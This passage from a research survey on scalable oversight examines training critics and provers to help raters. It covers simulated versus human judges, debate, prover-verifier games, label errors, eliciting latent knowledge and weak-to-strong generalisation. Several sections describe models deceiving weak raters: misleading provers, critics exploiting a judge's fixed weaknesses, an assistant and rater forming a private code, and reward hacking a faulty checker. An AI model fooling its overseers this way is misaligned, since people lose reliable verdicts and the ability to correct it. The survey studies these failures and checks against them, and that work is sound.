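Nineteen people moved from the wrong claim to the right one, and four moved the other way. Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were too large to attribute to chance. Most of the models were still far more accurate than the people, whose final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing (95% interval about 47% to 68%). The models were poor stand-ins because they responded differently to the debates. For training a critic, that difference matters more than the models' overall accuracy, since the critic learns only from verdicts that its help can change.

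Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate gave them little new information. They also consider whether debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. That would explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to the debaters in capability, and for Gemma, which may be too weak to assess their arguments. This explanation fits the human judges less well, because the capability gap was presumably largest for them and they still benefited.

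A developer might try to make a model more like a human rater by telling it to hold a mistaken belief. Carro and colleagues tried this with a prompt, and the simulated people were much harder to correct than real ones. Among people who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy on the specific claims rose from 20% to 44%. Given the same kind of false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 4% to 20%. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

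Panels of three, formed after the experiment by combining individual votes, were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Talking in small groups for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among people who discussed the debate with two models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could easily be chance.

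Discussion could make a panel's verdicts worse when all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Requiring them to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 19% and 26%, though the reversal was not statistically reliable with three judges.

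These comparisons are all between averages. During training, the algorithm compares several critiques of the same program, so the critique that helps the model most should also be the one that helps people most. Carro and colleagues didn't measure whether it is. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) suggests it might not be, although its simulation replaced patients, not raters. The trained interviewer did better than the untrained one with both simulated patients and clinicians playing patients, but the improvement was larger with simulated patients. Across 60 scenarios, the size of the gain with a simulated patient hardly predicted the gain with a clinician (a correlation of 0.14, with an interval that includes zero). The difference between two noisy scores is very noisy, so the true relationship may be stronger. Still, a simulation can correctly show which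 of two models is better on average and be a poor guide to individual cases.

### Prover-verifier games

The best evidence that training against a model can help people comes from prover-verifier games. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced them as a way to train a weak rater, the verifier, together with a more powerful assistant, the prover. The verifier is rewarded for correct verdicts, and the prover for getting a yes verdict, whether or not it is correct. In one task, the verifier had to determine whether a small image contained a plus sign of a certain colour, but could inspect only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus sign if there was one, and otherwise the location of the most similar-looking patch. The verifier learned to check that location.

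In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to school maths problems with known answers. One large model played two provers, with the role set by its prompt. The helpful prover tried to convince the verifier with a correct solution, and the misleading prover tried to convince it with a wrong one.

In the version that worked best, they compared the verifier's score for each solution with the average for that problem and role. A solution with a below-average score earned −1. One with an above-average score earned the difference if it was right or wrong as its role required, and lost that amount otherwise. The table compares these rewards with a rater-accuracy reward, counting an above-average score as acceptance:

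| Solution | Verifier's score | Helpful prover | Misleading prover | Rater-accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Right | Below average | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Below average | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The helpful prover's reward favours the same outcomes as a rater-accuracy reward except in the last row. A model therefore can't earn it by writing obviously bad solutions of its own, as it can with a rater-accuracy reward.

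In each training round, they first trained a new verifier from the same starting point, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds. They then trained the provers against it on a separate half of the problems. Later verifiers had therefore been trained on solutions from earlier misleading provers, and the provers needed more training to fool them.

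To test whether this helped people, they gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 verdicts. A model trained only to get right answers came to write long, strange solutions, which people judged more slowly and less accurately. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct.

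This is transfer from a model to people, since nobody trained the prover on human verdicts. But the contractors could have solved these problems themselves with more time, and a time limit only roughly imitates a lack of expertise. There is weaker evidence that the misleading prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

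The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, the provers produced repetitive nonsense, and when it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They did not tune the settings for each size, so other sizes might work too.

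Training for readable solutions lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by training a solver for correctness, then training a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions for a verifier without changing the answers. The solver's accuracy was 57.0%, and it was 56.9% after translation, while a single prover trained in the usual way reached 22.3%. Like a critic, the translator explains an answer it can't change. Kim and Lee tested the translations only on models, so whether they help people is unknown.

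### Should the rater learn too?

A frozen rater has fixed weaknesses, and the assistant can find them during training, as critics did in the debate experiments. A developer with labels can train the rater on the assistant's latest output to help it resist new ways of misleading it.

An early attempt used debates about a passage that the judge could not see. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan rewarded copies of Claude 2 for convincing a judge, while training the judge to predict the correct answer from their arguments. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first had not simply learned facts that carried over to the new questions. The gain came from training the judge, since its earlier and later versions read arguments from the same set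 of debaters. As a more demanding test of debate, Radhakrishnan proposed freezing the trained judge and training only the debaters on a new task with known answers, to see whether the judge would become reliable there too.

The 2026 experiments in which a judge saw four of an image's 36 squares show how much a rater can gain from training on current examples. A judge trained and tested on random squares classified 61% of handwritten digits correctly. The researchers trained another judge on squares that an adviser had picked to persuade the current version of that judge, updating it after every batch, and it reached 96%. When it could also see which digit the adviser proposed, it accepted the proposal almost every time, and the proposal was right 94% of the time. The judge could rely on the adviser because it still penalised claims that didn't fit the squares, so the adviser did not benefit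 from making false claims. Adding an opponent did not meaningfully improve the results.

A developer can retrain a model judge after every batch, but not the human raters. After training on half a million labelled critiques, the judge may recognize how the critic phrases a false alarm, which a programmer who reads ten critiques a day would not. This training makes the judge harder to mislead but also a less accurate substitute for the programmer.

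### Signals that only the pair understands

If the rater and the assistant learn together, they can also develop a private code. Suppose the assistant writes critiques of programs, and happens to begin slightly more often with "Overall" when a program is correct and with "In general" when it is faulty. A rater model in training can learn this cue more easily than it can learn to follow an argument about file paths. Once the rater relies on the cue, the assistant gets more reward for using it consistently, because rewarding rater accuracy reinforces any reliable signal of the correct verdict. The two models could reach perfect accuracy while the rest of the critique became meaningless and told a human reader nothing.

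Anil and colleagues tested almost exactly this arrangement, on tiny tasks. As a comparison with their game, they rewarded a prover with the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gave to the correct answer. Band and colleagues used the same score, but here the verifier was learning too. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover to make it accept claims regardless of the truth. The verifier accepted every false claim, whereas one trained against a self-interested prover accepted almost none. Training with a prover that never lies doesn't reward a verifier for checking, and a critic trained only on rater accuracy never tries to mislead the judge either.

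Misleading provers remove some of these cues. A verifier might learn to recognise the honest prover's style instead of checking its maths, but then the misleading prover can gain reward by copying that style. Kirchner and colleagues saw this happen. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell almost perfectly which prover had written a solution, but in the last round it did little better than guessing. When the reward instead put following the instruction to be right or wrong ahead of being convincing, the two styles stayed distinct and later verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool.

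A developer could adapt this to critics by training a second critic to cause wrong verdicts and training the judge on critiques from both. The word "Overall" would stop being informative once the misleading critic used it about faulty programs. The method doesn't guarantee that people will understand the signals that remain informative. For example, a long formal proof is hard to fake, but most programmers couldn't read it.

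Freezing the judge prevents new codes from forming, but the assistant can still find odd phrases that the judge already responds to. The risk is probably greater when the assistant and judge are copies of the same model and have the same associations.

### What could a developer check?

The easiest check is to give the critiques to models that weren't used in training. If accuracy rises for the training judge but not for the others, the critic has probably learned something specific to that judge. The searcher that Jiang and colleagues trained passed a similar test, since it helped three different readers by similar amounts. Passing doesn't prove that people would benefit, because models from different companies can share a weakness. For example, a small Llama model learned a trick that also worked on GPT-4.1.

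A developer could also show the judge only part of each critique. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives weaker models longer and longer openings of a stronger model's reasoning and records how their accuracy changes. If a judge of critiques reached the right verdict after the first three words, before any bug was mentioned, it would be reading a signal. Similarly, if another model paraphrases a critique without changing its meaning and the judge's accuracy falls, the judge was relying on the wording.

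Anil and colleagues recommend testing a rater trained alongside the assistant by freezing the rater and then giving the assistant much more training to deceive it. This test exposed flaws in their cooperative verifier. A rater that passes may still have flaws that the test missed.

None of these checks can replace tests with people, but the tests can be fairly small. About 700 verdicts, half with the critic's help and half without, are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Four tests during the training run described earlier would take 2,800 verdicts, about half a percent of the number needed for the run. The tests should mix critiques from different stages of training in random order, to avoid the problem in Kirchner and colleagues' pilot. Where three people judge the same item, Carro and colleagues' results favour having them vote separately rather than confer.

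People's behaviour in these tests can also improve the simulated rater. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used simulated users to train an assistant to ask questions about what a user wants. Real participants benefited too, but they answered fewer questions with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, which the simulation had not predicted. They may have stopped once they felt they had communicated enough, and the paper proposes adding this behaviour to the next simulation. A simulated code reviewer might need a similar correction if real reviewers stop reading at the first plausible bug.

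## Where do the correct verdicts come from, and why not train on them directly?

Every rater-accuracy reward depends on someone, or some program, having already worked out the correct verdict. Developers have four main ways to get one:

| Source | Example | Cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | A test suite runs a program | Cheap to run, but someone must write the tests | Misses bugs that no test covers |
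| Answer hidden from the rater | The question's author has read the whole story and the rater hasn't | Someone must write each question and know its answer | Raters lack time or text, not skill |
| Expert annotation | A doctor assesses a model's diagnosis | About half an hour per question | Experts disagree, and the model's answer may sway them |
| Check of one disputed claim | A critic doubts a date and a program looks it up | One check instead of one for every claim | The rest of the answer stays unchecked |

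Automatic checks are the cheapest source of verdicts, and the direction of their errors depends on what they check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. Programs that compare a maths answer with a reference almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because the same number is written differently, such as "1/2" and "0.5". Test suites tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs. On a benchmark of real software bugs, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Accepting wrong programs is the more worrying error for training critics, because a critic that finds a real bug the tests miss, and convinces the rater, gets no reward if the program is labelled correct.

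Inserted bugs are one example of a hidden answer, since the person who planted the bug knows where it is. Time-limited reading is another. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The labels are fairly reliable because anyone can check the answer by reading the whole story. But a model can help such a rater just by quoting the right passage, without learning to explain something the rater doesn't understand.

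### What experts cost

For subjects where neither method works, developers need experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains solutions to problems in medicine, law, maths, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Specialists provided most of the labels. In the medical part, two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions and assessed GPT-4's answer. They each spent a median of 29 minutes per question, or roughly 300 hours altogether.

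Even so, the clinicians agreed with the official answers only 51% to 59% of the time. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, and the researchers marked these as unreliable. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers had picked them so that GPT-4 disagreed with the official answer on 80% of them. This probably also selected more questions whose official answer is wrong.

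The clinicians could read GPT-4's answer while forming their own, which seems to have influenced at least one of them. The clinician who answered all 319 questions agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the first 149. The researchers then warned that the model did badly on these questions. On the rest, agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58% and agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' answers hardly changed.

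### Checking one claim

Experts or programs can save effort by checking only what is in dispute. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write short biographies and a critic to pick out a claim likely to be false. An automatic checker compared that claim with Wikipedia. The critic earned a point if the claim was false, and the writer earned it if the claim was true. The critic therefore gained nothing from a persuasive false alarm, which could have won a debate.

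With eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the trained writer's claims were correct, up from 65.3% before training. A writer trained by checking every claim reached 86.7%, and its training took about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the first writer. The results depended on the checker. When the researchers replaced its findings with random ones in a test with a smaller model, accuracy fell slightly below its starting level.

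Checking one claim can prove that a biography contains an error, but if that claim is true, it is only weak evidence that the others are. The accuracy of the label therefore depends on which claim the critic chooses. Wu and colleagues found that if they stopped training the critic, the writer learned to avoid the kinds of error the critic looked for, partly by including fewer facts.

### Testing non-experts against experts

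Sandwiching, described earlier, uses expert labels to test an oversight method rather than to train a model. In an example from Ajeya Cotra that Bowman and colleagues give, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model by questioning or retraining it, and doctors then assess the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert, except that the doctors can still catch their mistakes.

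Bowman and colleagues simplified this in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys took the place of the experts. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly:

| Who answered | Specialist exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
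| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed more than half the gap to the experts. But only four people did each task, after the researchers excluded one from each group who had done far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could provide in the situation sandwiching imitates. They were often too confident. On exam questions where their combined vote was almost certain, it was wrong 19% of the time.

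A developer who trains an assistant on expert answers can still test it fairly by training on some subjects and reserving others, along with their experts, for the final test.

Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model, and such experts are becoming harder to find. In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, the best model scored an F1 of 0.94 at telling GPT-4's right medical answers from its wrong ones, compared with 0.55 for a single clinician. The labels for this test were more reliable than any one clinician because the researchers used only questions where at least one of two clinicians had agreed with the official answer.

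### When labels are wrong

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, at random. A right verdict then matches its label with probability 1 − e, and a wrong verdict matches with probability e. If an assistant leads raters to the right verdict a share p of the time, its measured accuracy is:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The measured difference in accuracy between two assistants therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, but the better one still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, true accuracies of 70% and 80% are measured as 66% and 74%. Telling the assistants apart then takes about 510 verdicts for each instead of 290, by the calculation used earlier for comparing two accuracies. If 30% of the labels are wrong, it takes about 2,350.

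*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version for models rewarded for correct answers. It subtracts two shares from 1: the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. In its theory, training improves the model if the result is positive, does nothing if it is zero and makes the model worse if it is negative. When both shares are e, the result is again 1 − 2e.

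A wrong label on a program reverses the reward for every critique of that program. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested this kind of error by reversing the test results for all of a model's answers to randomly chosen problems. On simple Python problems, an 8-billion-parameter model ended within about one point of its normal score with up to 20% of problems reversed, and within about two points with 30%. At 40% it did much worse. The experiments were small, so the real losses could be larger. Plesner and colleagues also chose the errors anew each time a problem came up, whereas a mislabelled program in a dataset stays mislabelled, so a critic that sees it repeatedly could learn the mistake.

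Errors that labellers and raters share do more harm than random ones. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain the `startswith` trap, and the labellers, who don't know about it, mark all 10 as correct. One critic explains the trap, and the raters fail all 10. Another critic assures the raters that the path check is sound, and they pass all 10. On the other 90 programs, each critic leads raters to 72 correct verdicts.

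| Critic | True accuracy | Measured, 10% of labels wrong at random | Measured, trap mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the trap | 82% | 75.6% | 72% |
| Calls the check sound | 72% | 67.6% | 82% |

In both cases 10% of the labels are wrong, but only the shared mistake makes the worse critic score higher.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) shows how much label errors that aren't random can reduce a model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang trained a maths model using only its own wrong answers as labels, and it scored 8 to 10 points lower than with correct labels. They also checked 600 human-written labels for a task that turns questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the original labels were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. All these experiments trained models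 to answer questions, so the losses could differ for a model that helps raters.

An assistant has less opportunity to exploit bad labels than an answering model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a faulty checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A critic can't influence a label that the developer recorded before the critic wrote anything, so it can only learn where the existing labels tend to be wrong. It can influence the labels if labellers read the critique first, as the clinicians read GPT-4's answers.

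### Why keep the rater at all?

A developer with reliable labels could use them without a rater, either by rewarding the answering model for correct answers or by training a classifier to predict whether an answer is correct. Either method would avoid the noise that a rater adds. For example, a developer who only wanted verdicts on Alice's solutions would have done better to use Bob's own verdicts than to train him to convince the judge.

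For maths problems with answer keys and programs with thorough tests, this objection seems right to me on efficiency grounds, because the simpler method uses the same labels and wastes fewer of them.

Open-ended answers are different because an answering model keeps producing new ones, and each needs its own label. The 1,000-step training run described earlier has 512,000 outputs, and labelling them at 29 minutes each would take experts almost 250,000 hours. A critic can be trained on a fixed set of answers. If it used each of 6,400 labelled programs ten times, the experts would need about 3,100 hours.

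A classifier can reuse a fixed set of labels just as well, so this saving is no reason to prefer a critic. But a critic may generalize better. One that has learned to find counterexamples might still be useful on programs unlike any in the labelled set, while a classifier might have learned only what faulty programs in that set look like. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested on unfamiliar questions.

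Another reason to train an assistant rather than a classifier is that a hospital or software company may want a person to be responsible for the verdict, even if a classifier would be slightly more accurate. Keeping a person involved can also improve the verdict, but only if the person knows or can check something that the model can't. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, though that model was from 2022. On the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, a single clinician with the final say could easily overrule a better judgement.

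People can also inspect an explanation, whereas a classifier may give them only a number. The evidence that inspection works is weak. Recchia and colleagues had programmers examine GPT-4's arguments about whether programs were correct. The programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. A rater-accuracy reward would have given those 323 arguments the full reward whenever the rater accepted their verdict.

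Faulty reasoning is also hard to identify when it reaches the correct verdict. Recchia and colleagues found that when an argument reached the wrong verdict, the best model identified the flaw recorded by a programmer in 77% of cases, and human experts did so in 60%. When the verdict was right but the reasoning was faulty, these figures fell to 40% and 26%. Some arguments may have had several flaws, so a reader who named a different one could also have been right. Still, people who inspect explanations are more likely to notice a wrong conclusion than a bad argument for a correct one.

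### How much do labels add to a good judge?

A developer may need very few labels if a judge model can already estimate accurately how likely each answer is to be correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested this by training a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on maths problems. The reward was the probability that each answer was correct, as estimated by a judge with about 27 billion parameters that did not see the answer key.

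They first calibrated the judge, so that about 80% of the answers it rated at 80% would be correct. They did this by fitting two numbers to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, though in separate tests about 100 labels were enough. The adjustment lowered an estimate of 80% to about 71%, and one of 50% to about 36%. They then compared several rewards:

| Reward | Accuracy on new maths problems |
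|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Labels for the training problems therefore added nothing measurable, though the 95% interval allows a difference of nearly two points either way. It isn't clear that the calibration labels added much either, because calibration never changes which of two answers scores higher, and no run used an uncalibrated judge. Most of the useful information probably came from the judge's existing knowledge of maths. The judge was also much larger than the model it was training, which is the reverse of the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

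The judge was less reliable on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment using only problems that the small model usually got wrong. The judge's average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Without labels, a developer would not have known that the judge had become overconfident. The trained model reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, a gap that could be due to chance.

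The judge was also overconfident about programs. Before calibration, when it gave a program more than a 90% chance of being correct, the program was correct only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a model reading code without running it can't detect an unusual case that fails a hidden test. Calibrating on 100 labelled programs made the judge's estimates more accurate on average, but it can't show which confident verdicts are wrong. A critic could show that a verdict is wrong by giving the judge an input that makes the program fail.

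To train that critic, the developer would need labels from outside the judge. If the developer used the judge's own confident verdicts as labels, about a quarter of the programs marked correct would be faulty, and the critic would lose reward for exposing their bugs. The developer might not need many outside labels if the problems to label are well chosen. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained mostly on its own majority answers. Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems kept training from collapsing when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose the problems at random.

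## Does help trained on known answers carry over to unknown ones?

Researchers reward an assistant for raters' accuracy on labelled answers mainly in the hope that it will also make raters more accurate on answers nobody can label, such as a proof too long for any expert to check or a policy whose effects will take decades to appear. Nobody can measure this directly, because scoring the raters would require the missing labels. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers had labels but withheld them.

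The unlabelled answers can differ from the labelled ones in three ways. They may be harder, as when a critic trained on short scripts has to review an operating system. They may belong to another subject, such as contract law. Or they may call for judgement, as when competent people disagree about whether an experiment deserves funding even after reading everything. A single task can involve all three differences, as when a critic trained on Python helps someone assess a research plan in biology.

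### Two critics with the same reward

Even a perfect score on labelled answers leaves open what the critic has learned. Suppose one critic shows raters what a program really does, while another predicts what the labeller would say about the program and argues for that. If raters follow the critic's advice, these are the results:

| Program | Label | Critic that shows the truth | Critic that predicts the labeller |
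|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, and the labeller notices | Incorrect | 1 | 1 |
| Sound, and the labeller agrees | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty, but the labeller misses it | Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty in a way no labeller could spot | None | Rater is right | Rater is wrong |

The reward never covers the last kind of program, which is the kind developers want help with. When the two critics' rewards differ, the wrong critic gets the higher one, as happened when labellers missed the `startswith` trap. Even with perfect labels, the two critics would only earn equal rewards.

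*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system guards the diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan and choosing plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can label only simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

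Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator puts what the system has inferred about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor either. When a plan is too sophisticated for people to follow, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator says the diamond is safe.

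Labels that don't depend on anyone's judgement help to some extent. If someone inserts and records a bug that most reviewers would miss, a critic that predicts reviewers' opinions is marked wrong. But a critic could learn to predict what a person who knew about the insertion would say, which wouldn't help it find faults that nobody inserted. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of richer datasets and argued that none solved the problem.

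Other proposals try to make training less likely to produce the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the system's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random number to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then describes that situation.

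These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure if they can think of one plausible situation in which it would fail. They therefore show that training might produce the simulator, but not how likely that is.

### Which critic does training favour?

A small mathematical model suggests that the answer depends on where training starts. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, or ways of behaving. Let wᵢ be the share of outputs that come from policy i, rᵢ its average reward, and R the average over all outputs. Reinforcement learning then changes the logarithm of each share, apart from a term common to all of them, at the rate:

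wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Policies that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear. When two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger share grows faster.

Suppose 10% of a model's critiques come from the truthful policy, 20% from the one that predicts the labeller, and 70% from a careless policy that earns less reward. The first two always earn the same reward, but by the time the careless share has fallen to 7%, the labeller-predicting policy produces 80% of the critiques and the truthful one 13%. If their starting shares had been swapped, the truthful policy would have produced 80%. Developers therefore have a reason to care which critiques a model imitates before reinforcement learning begins.

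Barzdukas and colleagues built a model to show this kind of selection. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma to imitate two characters equally often. One answered multiple-choice questions marked "A" and refused those marked "B", and the other did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on the questions marked "A" only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the ones marked "B", although the questions themselves were the same. The researchers designed the model to fail in this way, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training has the same result. It does show that a model that can do a task, and has just improved at it in one setting, may still not do it in another.

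### From easy questions to hard ones

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises early work on this gap, which was encouraging but inconsistent. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy tasks carried over more reliably for reward models than for models that produce answers. That would be promising for training critics, whose work is closer to evaluating answers than to producing them.

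In a later, finer test, Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models, sorted each benchmark's questions into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Improvements carried over best to neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

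It's hard to say what this means for critics. Developers call a question hard when people can't label it. Kordi and colleagues measured how hard questions are for models, and found that this has little to do with how hard they are for people. Some programs that no human reviewer can judge correctly might be easy for the critic. Their models also learned by imitation. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small planning problems improved results on larger ones under every method tried except plain imitation, and that reinforcement learning carried over best.

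Related work keeps the same questions but uses less accurate labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as an analogy for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Researchers score such methods by the performance gap recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time when trained on correct labels but is right 65% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap.

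Jan Leike's talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the strong model did noticeably better than its supervisor on a range of language tasks, but barely better on reward modelling, where it had to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Leike, who worked on the project at OpenAI, said that reward modelling was the task he really cared about, and took the result as some evidence that RLHF won't scale to more capable models. He added that people differ from small models, so the analogy proves little.

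By 2026, AI agents had made much faster progress on this problem than people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. One of the four used reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques for the weak one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and found a method that recovered 97%.

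The best method also worked on maths and programming. Another of the agents' methods worked on maths but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. When the researchers adapted one of the leading methods to Anthropic's training system and a far larger model, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise.

The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, which a developer with unlabelled questions can't do. The hidden labels therefore guided their choice of method. The 97% result shows that weak labels can be nearly enough once someone has found the right method, but the agents found it by checking a great many predictions against the correct answers.

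### From one subject to another

A skill can fail to carry over even when the change is much smaller than a new subject. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, the models that improved on larger planning problems gained almost nothing, and sometimes got worse, when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different format. Training in two stages on a suitable mixture of data largely overcame this, so developers may be able to improve transfer by varying the training data.

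Training also sometimes carries over surprisingly well. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe gave a safe sequence a better score than a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 67%.

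Helpers trained to inform raters have shown some carryover to new kinds of questions. The calibration that Band and colleagues taught with trivia carried over only partly to biomedical questions, and CriticGPT, which was trained to critique code, found some problems in answers that contained no code.

A critic has to know which verdict is right and persuade the rater of it, and these two abilities may not carry over equally well to new problems. Google DeepMind's team found a sign of this when it repeated the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* with a fifth of the training problems. Alice, the model answering the problems, learned faster with less data, whether she was rewarded for matching the correct answer or for winning the judge's approval. But her reward on new problems fell well behind her reward on the training problems when she had to be correct, and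 only slightly behind when she had to convince the judge.

The researchers conclude that convincing or exploiting a judge generalises more easily than solving maths problems. They attribute this to a judge's weaknesses being much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. They warn that a few exploitable training problems could therefore have effects far beyond those problems.

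That experiment rewarded approval, so it doesn't show what rewarding rater accuracy would do. Training with labels would penalize Alice whenever she persuaded the rater of a wrong answer, but only on the training problems. On a new subject, she might still try to persuade the rater without knowing enough to be right.

Suppose raters are right 65% of the time alone and accept a critic's verdict 90% of the time. On the subject it trained on, the critic is right 90% of the time, and the raters' accuracy rises to 87.5%. On a new subject, the critic is right only 55% of the time but sounds just as convincing, so the raters' accuracy falls to 56%, nine points below what they would manage alone. Nobody would notice this drop without labels for the new subject. If the critic had also become less convincing, and raters accepted its verdict only 20% of the time, they would still be right 63% of the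 time.

### From facts to matters of judgement

The third gap is the widest. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task crisp if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy if they don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define one. The worrying ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the safety of another.

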